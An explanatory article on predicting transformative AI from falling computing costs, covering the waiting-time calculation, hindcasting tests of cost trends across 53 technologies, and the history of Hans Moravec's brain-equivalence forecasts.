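# Predicting transformative AI from falling hardware costs: the method, its track record and the objections

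## How falling computing costs are turned into a date for transformative AI

Computing has been getting cheaper since the first electronic computers, and since the 1970s forecasters have used that decline to estimate when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human abilities or transform the economy. They estimate how much computing such an AI would need, find what that much computing costs today, and project the falling price forward to the year when somebody could plausibly pay it. That year is the forecast, or at least its starting point.

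The statistician I. J. Good made an early attempt in 1970. He took an existing estimate that the human brain has about 10¹² (a million million) neurons, assumed that electronic parts would continue to shrink as they had before, and projected a machine of roughly human intelligence for 1993, give or take ten years. No such machine existed by the end of that window in 2003. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) places Good first in a line of forecasters that runs through the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil to the present. The paper, which describes how the AI developer Google DeepMind plans to keep advanced AI safe, still draws on the same kind of reasoning.

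Many recent forecasts try to predict when transformative AI will arrive. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) used the term for AI that sets off a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition is based on AI's effect on the world, a system with large gaps in its abilities would qualify if it sped up science enough, but one as clever as any human would not if nobody used it.

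### Price-performance and the straight line

Price-performance is how much computing a fixed sum of money buys, adjusted for inflation. For graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, the usual unit is FLOP/s per dollar. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a machine can do each second. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this figure in constant 2024 dollars. The measure covers only the purchase price of the chip, not electricity, cooling or buildings, and it uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs may not reach.

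When a dollar buys twice as much computing, a given amount of computing costs half as much, so a record of price-performance over time also gives a cost curve. The cost of computing has tended to fall by a similar percentage each year. This kind of decline is exponential and has a constant halving time, which is the time the cost takes to fall by half. Suppose a computation costs $1 million today and the halving time is 2.5 years, a fall of about 24% a year. The computation will cost $500,000 after 2.5 years, $250,000 after five years, and a little under $1,000 after 25 years, or ten halvings.

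On an ordinary chart, the line for computing costs falls steeply and then flattens near zero, where the later halvings are too small to see. Forecasters therefore prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap between $1,000 and $10,000 is as tall as the gap between $10,000 and $100,000. Each tenfold gap is one order of magnitude. A steady percentage fall appears as a straight line on this scale, which makes it easy to extend into the future.

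### The four steps

The ruler gives a price for computing in some future year. To get from that price to transformative AI, a forecaster has to argue four things:

1. The cost trend continues until the date in question.
2. Some known amount of computing, the threshold, is enough for the AI.
3. Once that much computing is affordable, someone can build the AI.
4. The AI then changes the economy.

The laws of physics would allow the trend to continue for a long time. Shah and colleagues cite a calculation by Seth Lloyd that computing power could not keep doubling every 18 months past 2250. Engineering difficulties or a shortage of money could stop the doubling much sooner.

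The threshold is far less certain, because nobody has observed it. Most forecasters have based it on the human brain, and estimates of how much the brain computes vary enormously. AI Impacts, a project that gathers evidence on the future of AI, put the price of hardware equal to the brain in FLOP/s between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion, on a page it has since marked as out of date. When the same page compared brains and computers by how fast they pass information around, the range shrank to between $200 million and $7 billion, so the choice of unit matters a good deal.

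Forecasters have also defined the threshold in two ways. Moravec asked when a computer would match the brain's speed, measured in FLOP/s. More recent forecasters ask about training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A machine that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10²² FLOP in a year of continuous use, so it might be fast enough to run a certain AI but still need centuries to train it.

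Even if the threshold is right and the hardware is on sale, someone must still know what to do with it. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017), last updated in 2020, gave a 30% chance that hardware as powerful as a human brain, and no more expensive to run, already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later. These estimates are for hardware alone, and if such hardware did already exist, human-level AI did not promptly follow. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, relayed a similar point, that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, yet no one could build a tiny robot that looked after itself outdoors as a bee does. Karnofsky wrote in *"Biological Anchors" Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines* (2021)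 that, besides computing, a developer needs to hire researchers, run experiments and, above all, find a way to give the AI a huge number of practice attempts at the task that matters, which may be prohibitively hard for some tasks.

The last step, from a working AI to a changed economy, can take a long time too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when society measurably changes. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. AI may spread faster, since software needs no new factories. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months. But AI researchers seem to expect a gap. In a 2023 survey, their median date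 was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though some of that difference probably comes from the wording of the questions.

Each of these steps can be checked separately against the record. Moravec, Kurzweil and the 2020 Biological Anchors report each specified a cost trend and a threshold. DNA sequencing shows what happened in a field where prices fell even faster than in computing.

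### The waiting time

If the required computing costs C today and the halving time is H years, then after t years it will cost C × 2^(−t/H). Setting that equal to the budget and solving for t gives the wait:

years to wait = halving time × log₂(cost today of the required computing ÷ budget)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of times the cost must halve to reach the budget. Suppose the threshold would cost $1 trillion at today's prices and the richest plausible sponsor would pay $1 billion. The cost must then fall 1,000-fold, which takes about 10 halvings, since log₂(1,000) is about 10. If each halving takes 2.5 years, the wait is about 25 years.

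The calculation uses only the cost trend, the threshold and the budget. It includes no time for people to invent the AI or for the economy to absorb it unless the forecaster adds that time separately.

The 2.5-year doubling time in the example comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It fitted a line to 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.24 to 2.72. Epoch AI considered a doubling time below 2 years or above 3 implausible for that period. The table shows the wait in years for doubling times across that range and shortfalls of different sizes.

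| Cost today ÷ budget | Halving time 2 years | Halving time 2.5 years | Halving time 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 33 | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

For the 1,000-fold shortfall, then, the disagreement about the halving time moves the date by five years in either direction. The error grows with the length of the wait, so it is largest for the most distant forecasts. Epoch AI has also measured the price-performance of chips bought from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending. These newer data gave a doubling time of 1.7 years, which would cut the wait from 25 years to 17. But they cover only three years, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. It seems unwise to extrapolate 17 years ahead from such a short and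 uneven record.

A given mistake about the threshold, by contrast, shifts the date by the same number of years however near or far the original date was. If the AI needs ten times as much computing as the forecaster supposed, the date is later by log₂(10), or about 3.3, halving times, which is 8.3 years if the halving time is 2.5 years. An error of a factor of two shifts the date by only 2.5 years, but published estimates of the computing needed to match the brain differ by much more than that. The range that AI Impacts gave for the price of brain-equivalent hardware, from $100,000 to $30 quadrillion, covers eleven and a half orders of magnitude. At 8.3 years for each, that corresponds to a spread of about 95 years.

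The choice of budget matters just as much and gets less attention. Muehlhauser's examples include a 2009 prediction by Moravec that a computer equal to the brain would cost $1,000 in 20 to 30 years, and an AI Impacts estimate that an AI could compete with a person who earns $100 an hour in 12, 28 or 40 years, depending on the assumptions. A forecaster who waits for a $1,000 machine when a company or a government would pay $1 billion adds 50 years to the forecast. Budgets can also grow. If spending doubled every 2.5 years while costs halved at the same rate, the 25-year wait would shrink to 12.5 years. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the training compute needed for a given level of ability, shortens the wait in the same way.

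### What forecasters do with the curve

Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each used the trend to predict a date. This is the most demanding use because it needs a single figure for the threshold, and that figure must be accurate to within about an order of magnitude for the date to mean much.

In a 2021 essay, Karnofsky defends a more modest use of the method, to bound the date. The forecaster takes the highest threshold that anyone could reasonably defend and calculates when developers could afford to reach it. If the shortfall might be anywhere from 1,000-fold to a million-fold, the formula gives waits of 25 to 50 years at a halving time of 2.5 years. The forecaster doesn't know where in that range the threshold lies, but if transformative AI still hadn't arrived after 50 years, a lack of computing would no longer explain why. Karnofsky judged that by 2060 developers could afford to train models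 ten times the size of the human brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computing to attempt even once. He put the chance of transformative AI at no less than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100.

Neither bound is firm. The late bound assumes that forty years of money and effort would remove the other obstacles, an assumption based on general experience of research rather than on the cost curve. The early bound could fail because a breakthrough in methods could produce transformative AI well before computing reaches the assumed threshold. Karnofsky accepted both points and called the approach useful only when combined with informal reasoning about what it leaves out.

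Other forecasters treat the curve as one input among several. In the Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra replaced the single threshold with a probability distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, according to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. She combined this distribution with projections of hardware prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend. Her median date was 2052, which is no longer plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

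Shah and colleagues rely even less on the price-performance curve, and derive no date of their own. They say a forecast can be built from the long, fairly smooth improvement in price-performance and rough bounds on how much the brain computes, and they compare the resulting forecasts with surveys of researchers and predictions from a public forecasting site. They conclude that a wide range of dates is plausible, including dates before 2030, and that DeepMind should therefore favour safety measures it could put in place at short notice. This conclusion would hold even if the estimated threshold were far off.

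### Why the method appeals

The price of computing has a longer record than most quantities in technology. Epoch AI quotes an estimate by AI Impacts that the price-performance of ordinary processors has risen tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, close to the rate Epoch AI found for GPUs. Forecasters can also extend the trend without knowing what future chips will look like. Muehlhauser observed that it is probably easier to predict how much computing a given sum will buy in twenty years than which design of computer will provide it.

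The alternatives look weaker. Shah and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who analysed 95 predictions about AI and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Many of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. Muehlhauser also cites a large retrospective study of technology forecasts in general, in which extrapolations of measured trends usually did better than expert judgement.

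Software offered no comparable trend to extrapolate. Hardware can be measured in FLOP/s and dollars, but there was no agreed unit for how much better one way of building an AI is than another, and in 2016 Muehlhauser could see no clear way to project such advances. Forecasters adjusted their hardware trends to allow for the difficulty of software, but these adjustments seemed to him to be based on intuition. Ten years later, Sarma and colleagues still credit compute-based models with using measurable quantities and forcing forecasters to state their assumptions. They also point out that these models assume a link between brain-equivalent computing and human-level AI that nobody has demonstrated.

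Muehlhauser put very little weight on the hardware extrapolations. He found it interesting that they agreed so closely with expert opinion, but the experts had known Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts for years and may well have taken their own dates from them.

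## Testing cost trends on solar panels and 52 other technologies

Forecasts of when computing will become affordable enough for transformative AI rely on the assumption that its price will keep falling at roughly the past rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested that assumption on 53 technologies, most of them unrelated to computers. They forecast costs after a given past date using only the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, usually called hindcasting, is a harder test than fitting a line to the complete record, since a line can fit past costs closely and still predict future ones badly.

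J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond took most of their data from a collection of cost records at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* reproduces the records, which run from 1929 to 2013. The 53 technologies include solar panels, Danish wind turbines, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and American milk, but 39 are industrial chemicals and metals. Only four count as hardware: transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes. Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on the five most recent yearly changes in cost. That is very little data, but using so few changes let them make 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

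### Why the errors accumulate

Farmer and Lafond model the natural logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

The drift, µ, is the average yearly change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. The shock is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K, so about two-thirds of shocks lie between −K and +K. For solar modules (the panels themselves, without wiring or installation), µ is −0.10 and K is 0.15. The price falls by about 10% in an average year, but a 5% rise or a 22% fall would not be unusual.

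The more traditional approach is to fit a straight line to log cost and treat each year's departure from the line as noise that doesn't affect the next year. Suppose a silicon shortage pushes the price of solar modules 20% above the trend. A forecaster using a fitted line expects the price to return to the line within a year, while one using a random walk expects a 10% fall from the higher price. In a random walk, each later shock moves the starting point again, so the price can wander further and further from its original path. The uncertainty therefore grows with time even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly, whereas someone who knew the slope of a fitted line exactly would be as sure about the price in 2050 as about next year's.

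In practice nobody does. The forecaster has to estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes, and a mistake in the estimate does more damage the further ahead the forecast goes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the formula is

average of (error ÷ K)² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where the error is in log cost. The τ in the last bracket comes from the accumulated shocks, and more data cannot reduce it. The τ²/m comes from the mistake in the drift and shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K as well. At a horizon of 20 years, the right-hand side is 200 with five past changes, about 52 with 16 and about 34 with 33. An endless record would still leave 20.

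The errors grew with the forecast horizon and shrank with longer records much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that carry over from one year into the next, so one unusually good year tends to follow another. They added a parameter for this, θ, and set it to 0.63, the value that best reproduced the errors. Because they chose θ to fit the errors, the match in overall size is weak evidence for the model. The stronger evidence is that a single value works for horizons from one year to 20, and for technologies whose costs fell by 1% to more than 50% a year. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the records were long enough to test this well.

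### From an error in price to an error in years

With the spillover included, the variance of the forecast (the square of its standard deviation) is

K² × A ÷ (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

For solar modules there are 33 past changes. Putting m = 33, τ = 20, K = 0.15 and θ = 0.63 into the formula gives A ≈ 82.9, a variance of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.16. The central forecast is a fall of 20 × 0.10 = 2.0 in log cost, which takes the price to 14% of its starting level after 20 years. One standard deviation is a factor of 3.2 in either direction, and two are a factor of 10. The range that covers about 95% of outcomes therefore runs from about 1% of the starting price to a third above it.

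Dividing the log error (1.16) by the yearly rate of fall (0.10) converts it to about 12 years. So if the central forecast has solar modules reaching a target price in 20 years, the standard deviation of that date is about 12 years. This shortcut understates the risk of a long delay, because the uncertainty grows the further ahead the forecast looks. Solving the model for the dates directly gives roughly a one-in-six chance that the price is below the target by year 12, and a one-in-six chance that it is still above the target in year 39.

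The cost of solar modules falls relatively slowly. The table shows the same calculation for three kinds of hardware, using the paper's estimates of µ and K and the same θ.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | K | Price error after 20 years (one standard deviation) | The same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | factor of 3.2 | 12 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | factor of 6 | 4 |
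| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | factor of 16 | 5 |
| Memory chips | 0.45 | 0.38 | factor of 18 | 6 |

The price of hardware in a given year is harder to predict than the price of solar panels, but the year when hardware will reach a given price is easier to predict. Hardware prices fall faster, so they make up for a few years of slow decline sooner.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies whose costs fall faster have larger shocks, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in log cost. This relationship gives a rough estimate of the uncertainty for AI chips. In the earlier example of a 25-year wait at a halving time of 2.5 years, a forecaster with 15 years of data would be uncertain by about nine years either way because of the cost curve alone. That is a lot of uncertainty for planning, but much less than the roughly 95 years between AI Impacts' lowest and highest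 estimates for hardware equal to the brain.

### Solar, nuclear and coal

The paper opens by comparing three sources of energy. Solar cells and commercial nuclear power are about the same age. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells were first put to practical use on a satellite in 1958. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars, and since 1980 modules have become about 10% cheaper each year. Nuclear electricity, meanwhile, has become two or three times as expensive. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a lasting trend. Adjusted for inflation, coal now costs about what it did in 1890.

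Coal is perhaps the easiest of the three to explain. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) distinguishes technologies from commodities such as coal. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, so better power stations can't push the total below the price of the fuel. Nuclear power is more worrying for forecasters because it was a new technology. A forecaster who assumed in 1960 that new technologies get cheaper would have been badly wrong about nuclear power, despite being right about solar. Experts expected nuclear power to be cheap, and for several decades they underestimated its cost in America by a factor of about three.

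The two researchers could not have fitted their model to solar prices since 2013, so those prices can be used to test it. Their parameters give a central forecast of $0.30 per watt for 2023, with a 95% range from $0.07 to $1.29. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the cost of modules in 2023 at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or about $0.23 in 2013 dollars. The price had therefore fallen by about 12% a year, somewhat faster than forecast, but was well within the 95% range.

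The price staying inside the forecast band is weak evidence, because the band is so wide that a price 50% above its 2013 level would also have fallen inside it. The price's closeness to the central forecast is better evidence. Baumgärtner and Farmer add that forecasts of renewable costs made with this method have typically stayed within their 95% intervals. However, Farmer co-wrote both papers, and solar is one of the most successful energy technologies.

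### Does time or production drive the fall?

Under the general form of Moore's law, cost depends only on time. In 1936, the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a rule for aeroplanes in which cost depends on cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. Under Wright's law, each doubling of that total cuts the unit cost by a fixed percentage. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

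*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasting to compare six such rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law only slightly behind. A rule that combined the two fitted past data well but made large, erratic forecasting errors, a sign of overfitting. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) again found Wright's law only slightly ahead. The two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

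The two laws perform so similarly because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage cut in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage cut per year. If cost falls as e^(−at) while cumulative production grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −a/g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and Nagy and colleagues found that the pattern held for nearly all the technologies they studied. Past data are therefore of little use for choosing between the laws.

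The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters once production stops accelerating. Suppose cost has been falling at a continuous rate of 10% a year while cumulative production has grown at 20%. The power in Wright's law is then −0.5, so cost halves each time cumulative production quadruples, which takes about seven years. If yearly output then levels off at its present rate, a fifth of everything made so far, the next two halvings still take about seven years each under Moore's law, but under Wright's law the first takes 15 years and the second another 60.

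Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so solar's growth will also have to slow before then. They forecast that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible assumptions about deployment. They consider this difference small compared with the uncertainty of the forecasts. They also cite a study that found higher demand brought prices down during the Second World War, as Wright's law implies, although a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well.

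If Wright's law holds for AI chips, money spent on them today would help make later chips cheaper. A slump in spending would then push back the forecast date for transformative AI, both because developers would have less to spend and because each dollar would buy less computing than the old trend implied.

### Technologies that never reach the database

All this evidence comes from well-documented technologies, most of which succeeded. Nagy and colleagues used every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of data on both cost and production, which excluded any product that was not sold for that long.

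Farmer and Lafond also chose technologies by what data was available, and then filtered them a second time. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, maize and gas pipelines, because they wanted to study technologies that improve. But they applied this filter to each complete record, including the years they then tried to forecast, which a forecaster working in 1980 could not have done. A technology that got cheaper for ten years and then climbed back to its old price would probably be dropped, so the test would leave out a case where extrapolation failed badly.

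The paper's results hold up when half the technologies are removed at random, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a random half of a filtered sample is still filtered. The published error bands are probably too narrow for a technology with a short record, when it is still unclear whether its cost will fall. This problem affects computing less, because its price had been falling for decades before most of the AI forecasts appeared.

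### When trends break

Farmer and Lafond ask why a particular trend should continue, even if most do, and they answer from their data, which contain several clear breaks in trend. Their model makes no special allowance for these breaks, but the measured errors include the forecasts that the breaks spoiled, so the error bands reflect them. They conclude that breaks happen, but "they are not so large and so common" as to make forecasting impossible.

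This is a good reply for a typical technology but a weaker one for any particular technology, because an error rate averaged over 53 technologies can't be used to predict which one will depart from its trend next. The cost of DNA sequencing abruptly left its earlier trend, and its shocks are by far the largest in the data, with a K of 0.83.

The reply is also weaker for long forecasts. Most of the tests stop at 20 years, but an AI forecaster may have to look 25 to 50 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond extended the horizon to 73 years and the results barely changed, but only one of the 53 records, the price of milk in the United States, is long enough to test a forecast more than 34 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond also mention studies in which computers improved at an accelerating rate over the long run, and suggest that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

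### Trends against expert judgement

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, an analytics firm, completed a study of past technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins's team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them against later events. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

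In a journal article from the same project, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that quantitative methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, but that experts had the highest share of predicted events that happened at all. A cost curve may therefore be a good way to predict when computing will become cheap, but a poor way to judge whether transformative AI will follow.

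Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, thought the project's methods were unusually transparent and commissioned a follow-up from the same researchers, but he was not convinced by the random guesses it used as a baseline. He also noted that forecasters in fields with plenty of data may look better because their questions are easier. That could easily explain part of the advantage here, because people extrapolate trends where a smooth trend exists and ask experts where it doesn't.

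*Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation, describes a fairer comparison in a 2021 study, which tested expert estimates and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws on the same questions about six energy technologies. Both methods tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts predicted faster reductions than occurred, so a forecaster can't correct for the bias by always shifting the date in one direction.

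Much of the favourable evidence comes from one circle of researchers. *Forecasting Technological Progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of their work on cost and performance trends at the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford, where Farmer also works. The 2013 and 2015 tests used nearly the same data, so they are not fully independent confirmations.

### What a unit cost leaves out

Every hindcast in these two tests is about the cost of a unit, such as a watt of solar capacity, a transistor or a tonne of ammonia. Units are awkward even for this limited purpose, because each television or transistor counts as one unit even though a modern television is much better than one from 1950 and a modern transistor differs greatly from an early one.

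A product can also stay expensive after one of its components becomes cheap. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but Baumgärtner and Farmer found no lasting fall in the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits. They therefore expect the price of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. A forecaster who predicted turbine prices correctly could still greatly underestimate the price of electricity.

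Forecasting how much people will use a technology is even harder than forecasting its cost. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond remarked that a simple extrapolation of solar power's growth would take it to 20% of energy consumption by 2027. They had a tested error band for their forecast of module prices but not for this figure, and hoped to develop one later. Of the 66 technologies they began with, transistors show the most statistically certain fall in cost. But the data cover only the price of a transistor, so a forecaster needs another source to estimate how many a human-level AI would need.

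## Hans Moravec's forecasts of computers to match the brain

I. J. Good's forecast of an intelligent machine by about 1993 comes from *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), in which he also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such a machine. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of past AI forecasts, quotes two earlier estimates. In a 1959 report, Good predicted 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, and in a 1962 article he gave a date of 1978 and a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Muehlhauser quotes the 1970 forecast as "c. 1994 ± 10", a year later than the date Shah and colleagues give. With either date, Good's central estimate moved about 15 years later between 1959 and 1970.

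Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave this kind of forecast a more careful basis and kept revising it for 35 years. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three predictions of human-level AI that individuals made between 1971 and 1992. Two are Moravec's, and all three extrapolate computer power.

Many leading AI researchers thought their computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, believed AI needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than faster computers. McCarthy jokingly put the number at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". In 1961 Marvin Minsky, another founder, thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. The IBM 704 ran at less than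 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Moravec, who was trying to make robots see, had concluded by the early 1970s that such machines were hopelessly slow.

### From the retina to the brain

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out his best-known calculation. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood its job and engineers had written programs that did something similar. The calculation has four steps:

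1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in the image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina.
4. Matching the brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion operations a second.

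Moravec estimated the computing that an efficient program would need to do the brain's job, which may be far less than simulating every neuron would take. Divided among 100 billion neurons, his estimate comes to 1,000 instructions a second for each, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a neuron. An advantage of his approach is that it doesn't require knowing how neurons compute. When a reader objected that structures inside the neuron might do some of the computing, Moravec could answer that the retina's output already reflects everything that happens inside the retina.

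The third step is much shakier. The journal published readers' replies in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). One came from Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of whole brain emulation. He doubted that the retina, a regular and nearly flat sheet, was a fair sample of the brain, since the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex might compute far more. He also pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded from this that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small. He seems to have got the direction wrong, because a brain equivalent to fewer retinas would need less computing, which would make Moravec's figure too large. Sandberg's own estimate, based on signals between columns of neurons in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's.

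Moravec replied that volume was a better guide than neuron count, because evolution can replace one large neuron with two small ones that use about the same resources. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing than other tissue of the same size. So the estimate of 100 million MIPS could easily be too high or too low by a factor of ten or more.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of the brain's computing power, but neither supports it much. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to do that, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent measure of that fraction, so an estimate ten times higher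 or lower could have passed the same test. The second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, which is about the ratio in most computers. This check depends on a guess about how much a synapse stores.

### A brain for $1,000

In 1998 the most powerful supercomputers ran at a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to be powerful enough to match the brain within a decade. But he didn't expect anyone to use one as an artificial person while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were available. He argued that humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

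Personal computers had just passed 100 MIPS, so they needed to become a million times faster to match the brain, which takes 20 doublings. Moravec had plotted the price-performance of 150 computers and calculators since 1900 and found that the doubling time was getting shorter. It was two years until about 1980, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the late 1990s. Starting from 1997, those three rates give 2037, 2027 and 2017, and Moravec settled on the 2020s. The essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* gives the same millionfold gap for 1999 personal computers and predicts that closing it will take two or three decades.

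Moravec knew that many engineers in 1996 expected the trend to end. He recalled similar warnings from the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres across and experts listed half a dozen reasons why they could not shrink much further. Manufacturers solved all of these problems, and progress sped up. This was fair evidence against the 1996 warnings, but it didn't show that the doubling time would stay at one year. By 2009 Moravec himself thought that price reductions had slowed, and he allowed another 20 to 30 years.

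### How the threshold and the date moved

In a 2004 account, Moravec was unusually frank about how often he had changed his forecast. The table combines that account with his forecasts from 1988, 1998 and 2009.

| Year of forecast | Operations per second needed | Price of the machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | The price of a supercomputer | Late 1990s |
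| 1988 | 10 trillion | $10 million | Before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | $1,000 | By 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2020s |
| 2009 | 100 trillion | $1,000 | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec got his estimate of 1 trillion by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo Moon landings that would wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the decade he could see that no government would pay for it. In the mid-1980s he based his estimate on the retina instead and scaled it up to the whole brain by the number of neurons, which gave 10 trillion. Scaling by volume gave his 1998 estimate of 100 trillion.

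Moravec's forecast slipped 46 years, from 1984 to 2030, mostly because he changed his view of what anyone would pay. In 1974 he calculated that the cost of a transistor had been falling 100-fold every decade. At that rate, each tenfold increase in the threshold added only about five years to the forecast. The price he assumed buyers would pay fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of about 3 million, which added about 32 years.

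Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain rose tenfold again. His forecast date for a $1,000 machine with that much power stayed about the same, because his newer data showed computing prices falling faster.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Moravec's 1988 forecasts come from his book *Mind Children*, and later writers disagree about what he predicted there. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of forecasts based on the brain's computing power, includes an imaginary conversation in which Moravec forecasts strong AI for around 2010. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and several other readers replied that this confuses a forecast about hardware with a forecast about AI.

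In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second. If the trend continued, he wrote, a supercomputer costing $10 million would reach that speed before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would reach it by 2030. Both dates are for hardware. He separately wrote of machines reaching "human equivalence in 40 years", or about 2028, and described robots that would work alongside people in half a century, with far better reasoning than ours and similar perception and movement.

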